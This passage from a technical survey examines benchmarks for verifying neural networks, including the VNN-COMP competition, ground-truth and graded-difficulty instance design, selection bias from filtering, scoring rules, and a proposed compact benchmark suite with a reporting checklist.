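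The more serious error was a false "verified" verdict. Troxell and colleagues found it in separate tests where the permitted change was larger than r, so a counterexample had to exist. The 225 robust instances can't expose this kind of mistake.

The cause was an ordinary programming error. A verifier can disprove local robustness by finding one wrong class that can win. One popular verifier, which the paper doesn't name, could check the wrong classes one after another in a preliminary step but return only the last result. For an image of a 3, it might find that class 1 can win, then find that class 9 can't, and report the image as verified. The developers have since corrected the step, which now reports a violation as soon as it finds a wrong class that can win and reports a proof only after ruling out every wrong class.

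Some of the known answers are less certain than others. The labels for the polynomial networks come from a numerical search from 50 random starting points, which could miss a violation. The labels in the second row depend on an optimisation solver, and such solvers normally have tolerances, so the instances closest to the boundary are the least certain. These two groups make up 53 of the 225 instances. The other constructions have mathematical proofs, although rounding in the program that runs the network could still matter.

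### Measuring why an instance is hard

A timeout alone doesn't show what stopped a verifier, so Troxell and colleagues compute five numbers for each instance, which they call its Difficulty Profile. The numbers are based on the margin, which for a classifier is the correct class's lead over the next best class.

The toy network from the first section is small enough that all five can be calculated by hand. Its property is y > −5, so the margin is y + 5, which equals 5 − |x₁ + x₂|.

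| Quantity | How to estimate it | Toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin, M | Smallest margin among sampled inputs | 1, at x₁ = x₂ = 2 |
| Relative gap of the interval bound, G | (M − L) / \|M\|, where L is the lower bound from interval arithmetic | (1 − (−3)) / 1 = 4 |
| Unstable fraction, U | Share of ReLUs whose intervals include both signs | 2 / 2 = 1 |
| Local complexity, A | Logarithm of the number of clearly different gradients among the samples | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
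| Effective gradient dimension, d | Average of (\|g₁\| + … + \|gₙ\|)² / (g₁² + … + gₙ²), where g is the gradient of the margin | (1 + 1)² / (1 + 1) = 2 |

A large G means simple bounds are very loose. A large d means the margin depends on many inputs at once, so splitting a few of them won't help much.

The profile helps explain some failures on older benchmarks. In a set of fully connected networks for handwritten digits, the last 16 of 90 instances had a G of at least 200,000, far higher than the rest, which suggests that loose bounds were the main obstacle. In oval21, a set of small convolutional networks, seven consecutive instances all had a d above 1,000, and at most two of the five verifiers could prove each one. The share of unstable neurons had little effect on timeouts when d was small.

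Troxell and colleagues tried and rejected 22 other measures. They rejected parameter count because it doesn't separate easy large networks from hard small ones, and many others because they correlated poorly with running times or timeouts. The five remaining measures may therefore fit these experiments better than they would fit new ones. The measures are also estimated from samples, and Troxell and colleagues ran the verifiers with only a limited number of random seeds.

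### Are artificial networks representative?

One could object that these networks are themselves unrepresentative, since nobody would deploy a classifier made of mutually exclusive pairs. A developer could also program a verifier to recognise the pattern without improving it on anything else.

The objection is largely right about comparisons of performance, because the ranking on VeriStress-GT poorly predicts the ranking on trained networks. Troxell and colleagues also ran the five verifiers on the handwritten-digit benchmark and oval21, using the same server but a time limit of six minutes. α,β-CROWN came first on the artificial instances, but PyRAT led on the digit networks, solving 47 of 90 instances to α,β-CROWN's 41, and Marabou led on oval21, solving 20 of 30 to α,β-CROWN's 15. NeuralSAT was a close second on the artificial networks but came last on the digits.

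The objection that the benchmarks are unrepresentative has much less force for tests of soundness. A sound verifier never gives a false proof on any network it accepts, so a single false "verified" verdict shows that a verifier is unsound, however artificial the network. The bug in the handling of wrong classes could also have affected ordinary image classifiers. But a verifier that passes the tests may still contain a bug that appears only with other layers, larger networks or different settings.

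Some constructions can also include realistic parts. The proof for pairs of ReLUs with different biases holds whatever values the earlier layers produce, so those layers could come from a trained image network. The final layers would still be artificial, and the property would be true for a reason unrelated to what the network learned.

Li and Nguyen's benchmark takes the opposite approach. It starts with a trained network and makes it harder to verify without changing what it computes. For example, a neuron that always passes on its input z can be replaced, for any constant t, by

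z = t + max(0, z − t) − max(0, t − z),

which introduces two unstable ReLUs if z can lie on either side of t. The correct verdict for the new network is the same as for the original, though it may still be unknown. But if a verifier proves the property for one version and finds a valid counterexample for the other, at least one of its answers is wrong. This makes it possible to catch some errors on trained networks without any ground truth.

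## What should a credible benchmark suite include?

A credible suite should let readers see why one verifier beats another. Its networks should differ in known ways, and some should be ordinary networks that nobody simplified for verification. The properties should be ones that someone would want to prove. The instances should range from easy to hard, and some should have known answers. Part of the suite should stay fixed so that results are comparable from year to year. VNN-COMP and several research groups have tried most of these ideas separately, and each idea has drawbacks.

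### Systematic variation

Most VNN-COMP benchmarks come from separate projects, so their networks differ in many ways at once. If a verifier does well on MetaRoom and badly on CIFAR-100, the reason could be the networks' depth, how they were trained, the permitted change to the input, or how the images were selected.

*Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification* (Xu, Shriver and colleagues, 2020) argues that no existing benchmarks represented the range of verification problems. To address this, it introduces GDVB, a benchmark generator that starts from one network, the seed, and produces variants with, for example, more layers or fewer neurons per layer. According to LESS Lab, which developed it, GDVB combines nine factors that affect how verifiers perform.

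Trying every combination takes too many networks. Four features with three levels each already give

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations.

GDVB borrows a method from software testing called combinatorial interaction testing, which can cover every pair of levels instead of every full combination. For four features, nine networks are enough:

| Network | Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Image size | Training |
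|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 64 | 8 × 8 | standard |
| 2 | 4 | 128 | 16 × 16 | adversarial |
| 3 | 4 | 256 | 28 × 28 | interval bounds |
| 4 | 8 | 64 | 16 × 16 | interval bounds |
| 5 | 8 | 128 | 28 × 28 | standard |
| 6 | 8 | 256 | 8 × 8 | adversarial |
| 7 | 16 | 64 | 28 × 28 | adversarial |
| 8 | 16 | 128 | 8 × 8 | interval bounds |
| 9 | 16 | 256 | 16 × 16 | standard |

In any two columns, each of the nine possible pairs appears exactly once. No smaller set could cover every pair, because the six pairs of features have nine combinations each, or 54 in total, and one network covers only six of them. The reduction grows with the number of features. Nine features at three levels have 19,683 combinations, but 27 networks are more than enough to cover every pair.

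However, the table omits some combinations of three levels. For example, it has no network with 16 layers of 256 neurons trained with interval bounds, so it would not reveal a weakness that appears only in such networks.

Researchers have used GDVB mainly to obtain hard problems. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* evaluates NeuralSAT on 60 problems generated with GDVB on CIFAR-10 images, alongside 426 properties from the 2022 competition. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* uses 90 screened GDVB problems. Screening can unbalance the design, because it may remove most of the problems for some pairs of levels.

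Training the variants is the main burden. Li and Nguyen note in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025) that creating benchmarks by retraining networks takes substantial resources and often leaves the correct verdicts unknown. The variants also need similar accuracy, because otherwise a difference that seems to come from depth could come from a network that never learned its task.

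### One task, several sizes

To find out how a verifier scales, researchers need networks of increasing size that perform the same task. TLL Verify Bench has such a series in eight sizes, but its networks are randomly generated and have only two inputs.

The networks in Konstantin Kaulen's Challenging Certified Training benchmark allow a more useful comparison. For each of three settings, Kaulen trained a seven-layer convolutional network and a wider version of it. Ladner and colleagues give the share of images on which α,β-CROWN timed out after 1,000 seconds:

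| Images and permitted change | Standard width | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.4% | 4.0% |

Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts in the first row but did not change them in the second. Each network was trained to match the change permitted in its test, so the effect of width seems to depend on how the network was trained and tested. Comparing network sizes under only one kind of training could therefore be misleading, and a suite needs at least two kinds.

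A series also shows where a verifier stops working, which an average hides. Suppose tool A solves 90% of the instances on the smallest network and 20% on the largest, while tool B solves 60% and 50%. Both average 55%, but someone with a large network should choose B.

### Ordinary networks

Benchmark proposers often simplify a network so that verifiers can handle it, as with the vision transformers and the object detector. Results on the simplified version don't show how verifiers would perform on the original. A suite should therefore include some networks that were trained for accuracy and not simplified for verification.

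VGG-16 is the clearest existing example, but participation is low, since only four of the 13 tools settled any of its instances in 2026. Two of the three traffic-sign networks are also accurate, classifying over 95% of German road signs correctly, but no tool has proved a property of them. A benchmark that no tool can solve doesn't help distinguish between the tools, though it shows where verification currently fails.

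Pairing each ordinary network with its simplified version would make the results more informative. If a verifier proves 60% of the properties of a transformer with batch normalisation but 5% with layer normalisation, its developers know to work on layer normalisation.

### Properties that matter in use

Properties that an engineer would care about take more work to write than local robustness properties, which need only an image, a label and a permitted change. For example, the ml4acopf benchmark uses networks that predict how much power each generator in an electricity grid should produce. Its properties limit how far a prediction may violate four kinds of constraint, such as the capacity of a transmission line, when demand varies. But its proposers admit that the variations in demand don't exactly follow physical laws.

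Until 2026, such properties were awkward to write in the VNN-LIB file format. Checking the grid constraints requires sines and cosines, which the format couldn't express, so the proposers added the calculation to the network itself. The part of the network that makes the predictions uses only matrix multiplication and ReLUs, but a verifier must also support trigonometric functions to run on the benchmark.

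LinearizeNN has a similar workaround. It tests whether a controller f stays close to a simpler linear model:

for every x in X: A·x + b + l ≤ f(x) ≤ A·x + b + u,

where A and b define the linear model and l and u are the permitted errors. The limits depend on the input x, but the proposers could only put conditions on outputs. They added a connection that copies the inputs to the output and another layer that computes the linear model.

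VNN-LIB 2.0 can relate inputs to outputs directly and includes nonlinear operations. It can also compare two runs of the same network, as monotonicity requires:

for all x and x′ with x ≤ x′: f(x) ≤ f(x′).

With the old format, a proposer who wanted to state a property comparing two runs of a network had to build a doubled network. The new format keeps the property separate from the network, so others can see exactly what a proof covers. The proof is no easier, since a verifier still has to bound both runs.

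Four benchmarks in the 2026 extended track exist only in the new format, with 50 instances each. Two of them concern ACAS Xu. Judging by their names, one tests monotonicity and the other compares pairs of similar networks. The property turned out to be false in every instance of the monotonicity benchmark and of smart_turn_multimodal, another of the four. These two benchmarks therefore test whether a tool can read the new properties and find counterexamples, but not whether it can prove that a property holds.

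### Graded difficulty

After the first three editions of VNN-COMP, the organisers asked for benchmarks that are "not so easy that every tool can solve all of them". Instances that no tool can solve are just as uninformative for comparing tools. A suite needs instances between these extremes, with enough levels of difficulty that a better tool solves noticeably more of them.

SuperSimple, the baseline tool that never splits a problem, helps measure how easy a benchmark is. The table compares the share of instances it solved in 2026 with the best tool's share.

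| Benchmark | SuperSimple | Best tool |
|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare (malware classification) | 99.3% | 100% |
| CORA (image classification) | 81.7% | 84.4% |
| ACAS Xu | 49.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 80.0% |

MalBeWare needs almost no search, although its networks have up to 1.5 million parameters. A simple method fails on half of ACAS Xu, but that benchmark is also saturated because several mature tools now solve every instance. Across the regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. Good tools therefore differ from simple ones mostly in how many proofs they find, and a suite should grade proofs with particular care.

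Kaulen graded instances by running time. For each of the six networks, the benchmark includes two instances that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that timed out. That makes

6 × (2 + 2 + 3 + 3) = 60 instances.

In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them, with an average time limit of six minutes. The grades spread the results well, but they measure difficulty only for α,β-CROWN. Some instances on which it times out might be easy for another tool, and some that it solves in ten seconds might be hard.

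### ReluSplitter

ReluSplitter, the tool behind Li and Nguyen's benchmark, makes existing instances harder without retraining by turning stable neurons into unstable ones.

Consider a neuron whose input z always lies between 2 and 6. It is always active, so it passes z on unchanged and a verifier can treat it exactly. The network can compute the same value as

4 + max(0, z − 4) − max(0, 4 − z).

For z = 3 this gives 4 + 0 − 1 = 3, and for z = 6 it gives 4 + 2 − 0 = 6. But both new ReLUs are unstable, because z can lie on either side of 4. If a verifier bounds each of them above by max(0, s) ≤ s/2 + 1 and below by max(0, s) ≥ s/2, where s is the ReLU's input, it can conclude only that the result lies between

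z − 1 and z + 1.

The verifier previously computed the exact value, but now has an error of up to 1 in either direction. If the property holds by a smaller margin than the errors from such neurons, the verifier has to split the problem into cases. One split at z = 4 makes both ReLUs linear again, but ten such neurons can lead to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases.

In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the ReluSplitter instances and PyRAT solved 35.0%, according to Kaulen and colleagues. Both had solved at least 99% of ACAS Xu, one of the four benchmarks that ReluSplitter started from. The harder instances therefore showed a difference between the two tools that ACAS Xu did not.

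This didn't last. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances of a new version, and PyRAT solved 78.3%. Seven tools, including SuperSimple, found all 24 counterexamples, so the tools differed mostly in how many of the other instances they proved.

The 120 instances are also less varied than they look. The 2026 version has 20 properties and 104 networks, which would fit 20 instances on four original networks plus five harder versions of each:

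20 + 5 × 20 = 120 instances

4 + 5 × 20 = 104 networks.

The verdicts are also consistent with six versions of each property, since 96 proofs and 24 counterexamples would correspond to 16 true and four false properties. If so, the benchmark tests only 20 different properties. Troxell and colleagues add that ReluSplitter varies just one source of difficulty. A tool that handles unstable ReLUs well may still perform poorly on attention or very loose bounds.

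### What filtering hides

Proposers can also raise difficulty by discarding easy instances, but this can change which tool wins. Suppose a proposer starts with 1,000 images. A simple bounding method proves 600 of them robust, an attack finds counterexamples for 250, and the proposer keeps the remaining 150. Two tools then give these results:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs among the 600 easy images | 600 | 500 |
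| Counterexamples among the 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Proofs among the 150 kept | 90 | 100 |
| Share solved in the filtered benchmark | 60% | 67% |
| Share solved of all 1,000 images | 94% | 85% |

B wins the filtered benchmark, although A settles 90 more images overall. The filter removed every image on which B did worse than the simple method.

The α,β-CROWN team filtered the vision-transformer benchmark in this way at both ends. The benchmark's description doesn't give the number of images removed, so readers can't convert the 61.5% that α,β-CROWN solved into a share of ordinary images. Removing the known counterexamples also let ACT claim every instance as verified without incurring a penalty. CIFAR-100 avoids this problem by keeping some counterexamples.

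Filters can also be unfair to simple methods. The filter for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet removed the images that suit simple bounds, so SuperSimple's lack of proofs there doesn't show that these bounds are useless on residual networks.

A proposer can avoid most of this by keeping a random sample of the discarded instances and publishing how many each step removed. The final verdicts should also be public, because they can differ from what the generation method would lead readers to expect. In TLL Verify Bench, half the properties should compare the output with a number inside its range, which makes them false. The other half use a number outside the range and should be false about half the time. About 75% of the properties should therefore be false, but in 2026 only 12 of the 32 were.

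### Known answers

Every suite needs some instances with known verdicts, which researchers can build from logic formulas, hidden counterexamples or networks that are robust by construction. *SoundnessBench* (2024) points out that known verdicts matter most for hard instances that only one verifier claims to have proved.

The instances with known answers should include both true and false properties. In 2025, all 50 SoundnessBench instances had counterexamples, so a tool could get a perfect score without proving anything. The 2026 version has 60 instances, and every tool that proved more than a few of them proved either 11 or 14, which suggests that 14 are true. α,β-CROWN's team had proposed the benchmark, but the tool received a penalty for one instance and finished behind Vibecheck.

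Another 2026 benchmark shows what can happen without known answers. In a set of 50 properties about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since

34 + 17 = 51,

at least one property counted as both true and false. Nobody received a penalty, probably because the counterexample was so close to the boundary that the organisers accepted it only within their tolerance.

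### Fixed and fresh instances

A suite needs some instances that stay fixed, so that researchers can measure progress from year to year, and some that are new each year, so that developers can't tune their tools to them. The VNN-COMP organisers listed benchmarks for tracking progress among their ideas in both the 2025 and 2026 reports.

NeuralSAT's results show why. Both reports list the same version of its code, although this could be a copying mistake. Yet the share of CIFAR-100 instances it solved rose from 56.0% to 68.5%, while the share of TinyImageNet instances fell from 76.5% to 68.0%. If the code was the same, something else must have changed, perhaps the images or the software on the machines. In that case, something other than changes to the tool may also explain part of α,β-CROWN's rise on CIFAR-100 from 64.5% to 80.0%.

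PyRAT's score on CIFAR-100 rose from 43.0% to 59.5%, but its team had also switched to a machine with a graphics processor. Rerunning last year's version of each tool on this year's machine would separate improvements in the tool from the effect of new hardware, but it would double the computing time for that part of the suite.

### Votes, tuning and the six-hour cap

The competition's rules also influence what its benchmarks measure. Tool teams have a reason to vote for benchmarks that suit their own tools. If tool A would score 100 on a benchmark and tool B would score 20, including that benchmark improves A's total relative to B's by 80 points.

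Teams don't necessarily vote strategically, and their vote excluded only six of 30 benchmarks in 2026. But those six included all four that require VNN-LIB 2.0. Teams may be reluctant to vote for a format that their tools can't fully read yet, which would delay benchmarks with the newest kinds of questions. A neutral panel could reserve a few places for such benchmarks, though some teams might then score zero on them.

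Tuning has a similar effect, because teams may choose different settings for each benchmark. The NNV team says it tailors its approach to each benchmark, while the NeuralSAT team says its tool needs no tuning. A score therefore reflects the developers' knowledge of the benchmark as well as the tool. Someone with a new network has the tool but not that knowledge, so König's tests with default settings are a useful complement. The organisers list less tuning as a goal, and one way to achieve it would be to keep a benchmark secret until the teams have submitted their tools.

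The cap of six hours per benchmark forces proposers to choose between many instances and long time limits:

| Instances | Average limit | Margin of error if a tool solves half |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 108 seconds | ± 7 percentage points |
| 60 | 6 minutes | ± 13 percentage points |
| 20 | 18 minutes | ± 22 percentage points |

The margins are 95% ranges for a random sample. Most image benchmarks use many instances with short time limits, which favours tools that are fast at the start over slower ones that would eventually solve more.

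The cap exists because computing is expensive. If every instance ran to its limit, the 2026 suite would take 147.5 hours for each tool. The organisers have published their evaluation platform so that teams can run tests on their own servers, which may eventually let the competition stop using Amazon's machines.

### How software verifiers compete

SV-COMP, the yearly Competition on Software Verification, has compared tools that check ordinary programs since 2012. Its tasks come from a large public collection that researchers add to, and each task has an expected verdict. Some of these verdicts turn out to be wrong, but anyone can propose a correction. In VNN-COMP, by contrast, most verdicts depend on what that year's tools find.

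SV-COMP also asks for evidence of both bugs and proofs. A tool that reports a bug describes how to reach it, and a tool that claims a proof supplies a "correctness witness", usually a set of facts that hold at certain points in the program. A separate checker uses these facts to try to reconstruct the proof. VNN-COMP requires evidence only for counterexamples.

The penalties are less different than they seem. In SV-COMP, a correct proof earns 2 points and a false one costs 32, so guessing "correct" pays on average if the chance of an error is below

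2 / (2 + 32) = 1/17.

The corresponding limit in VNN-COMP is 1/16. SV-COMP makes guessing less attractive by using expected verdicts and checking the evidence. It also limits tuning by requiring tools to use the same options across categories.

The public collection and the common settings would be fairly easy to adopt for neural network verifiers. Evidence for proofs would be harder to provide, because a witness for a program can be a short statement about a loop, while a proof about a network may need bounds for thousands of neurons.

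### A small model suite

The following design is an original, untested proposal that combines these requirements and is small enough for a research group to run on one machine.

| Part | Networks | Instances | Limit per instance | Maximum hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled variation | The nine networks in the first table | 90 | 2 minutes | 3 |
| Growing size | Five sizes, from 10,000 to 100 million parameters, each with two kinds of training | 100 | 3 minutes | 5 |
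| Ordinary networks | A standard residual network and a standard vision transformer, both unmodified | 20 | 15 minutes | 5 |
| Practical properties | A controller, a maintenance predictor and a power-grid network | 60 | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Known answers | Generated networks, with 30 true and 30 false properties | 60 | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Total | | 330 | | 17 |

The regular track in 2026 had a maximum of 132 hours, almost eight times as much.

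For the image networks in the first three parts, the proposer picks correctly classified images at random and doesn't discard any. For each image, a simple bounding method finds a permitted change at which it can still prove robustness, and an attack finds a larger one at which a counterexample exists. If these are 1/255 and 5/255, the five grades of difficulty are

1/255, 2/255, 3/255, 4/255 and 5/255.

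The verdicts at both ends are known if the bounding method is sound. The verdicts for the three grades in between are unknown. Each network gets two instances per grade, one that stays the same every year and one that the organisers draw after the teams have submitted their tools. In the other two parts, half the instances are also fixed and half are new. If a tool improves only on the fixed half, its developers have probably tuned it to those instances.

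Thirty false properties are enough to expose a fairly frequent error. If a verifier wrongly "proves" one false property in ten, the chance that at least one error shows up is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

An error that occurs once in a thousand false properties would probably go unnoticed.

The design can't rank tools with similar success rates. A verifier that solves seven of the ten instances on one network could have a true success rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. The controlled part is somewhat better because each level of a feature appears in three networks, or 30 instances. The practical properties still need someone who knows the application. The size series needs ten networks with similar accuracy, which may take longer to train than to verify.

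Results for each part should be reported separately, because a single total would again let a tool offset failures on ordinary networks with easy points elsewhere.

### A reporting checklist

Authors who use existing benchmarks can still make their comparisons much easier to judge. This checklist is also a proposal, based on the problems described so far.

| What to report | What it lets a reader judge |
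|---|---|
| Parameters, layer types, training method and ordinary accuracy of each network | Whether the results apply to similar networks |
| Effective input dimension and size of the input set | Whether input splitting could explain the result |
| Number of instances before and after each filter, and the tool that did the filtering | Whether the selection favours a method |
| Proofs, counterexamples, timeouts, crashes and unsupported networks, counted separately | Whether a tool is weak or merely incompatible |
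| Results of a simple baseline such as SuperSimple | How much of the benchmark needs a sophisticated verifier |
| Results with default settings as well as tuned ones | What a new user can expect |
| Solved instances at several time limits, with the hardware and memory | Whether more time or another machine would change the ranking |
| Number format and the check applied to counterexamples | Whether rounding could change a verdict |
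| Results on instances with known answers | Whether the tool makes false claims |
| Tool version, random seeds and the origin of each benchmark | Whether others can repeat the test, and who designed it |
| The smallest network or input set on which the method fails | How far the method scales |
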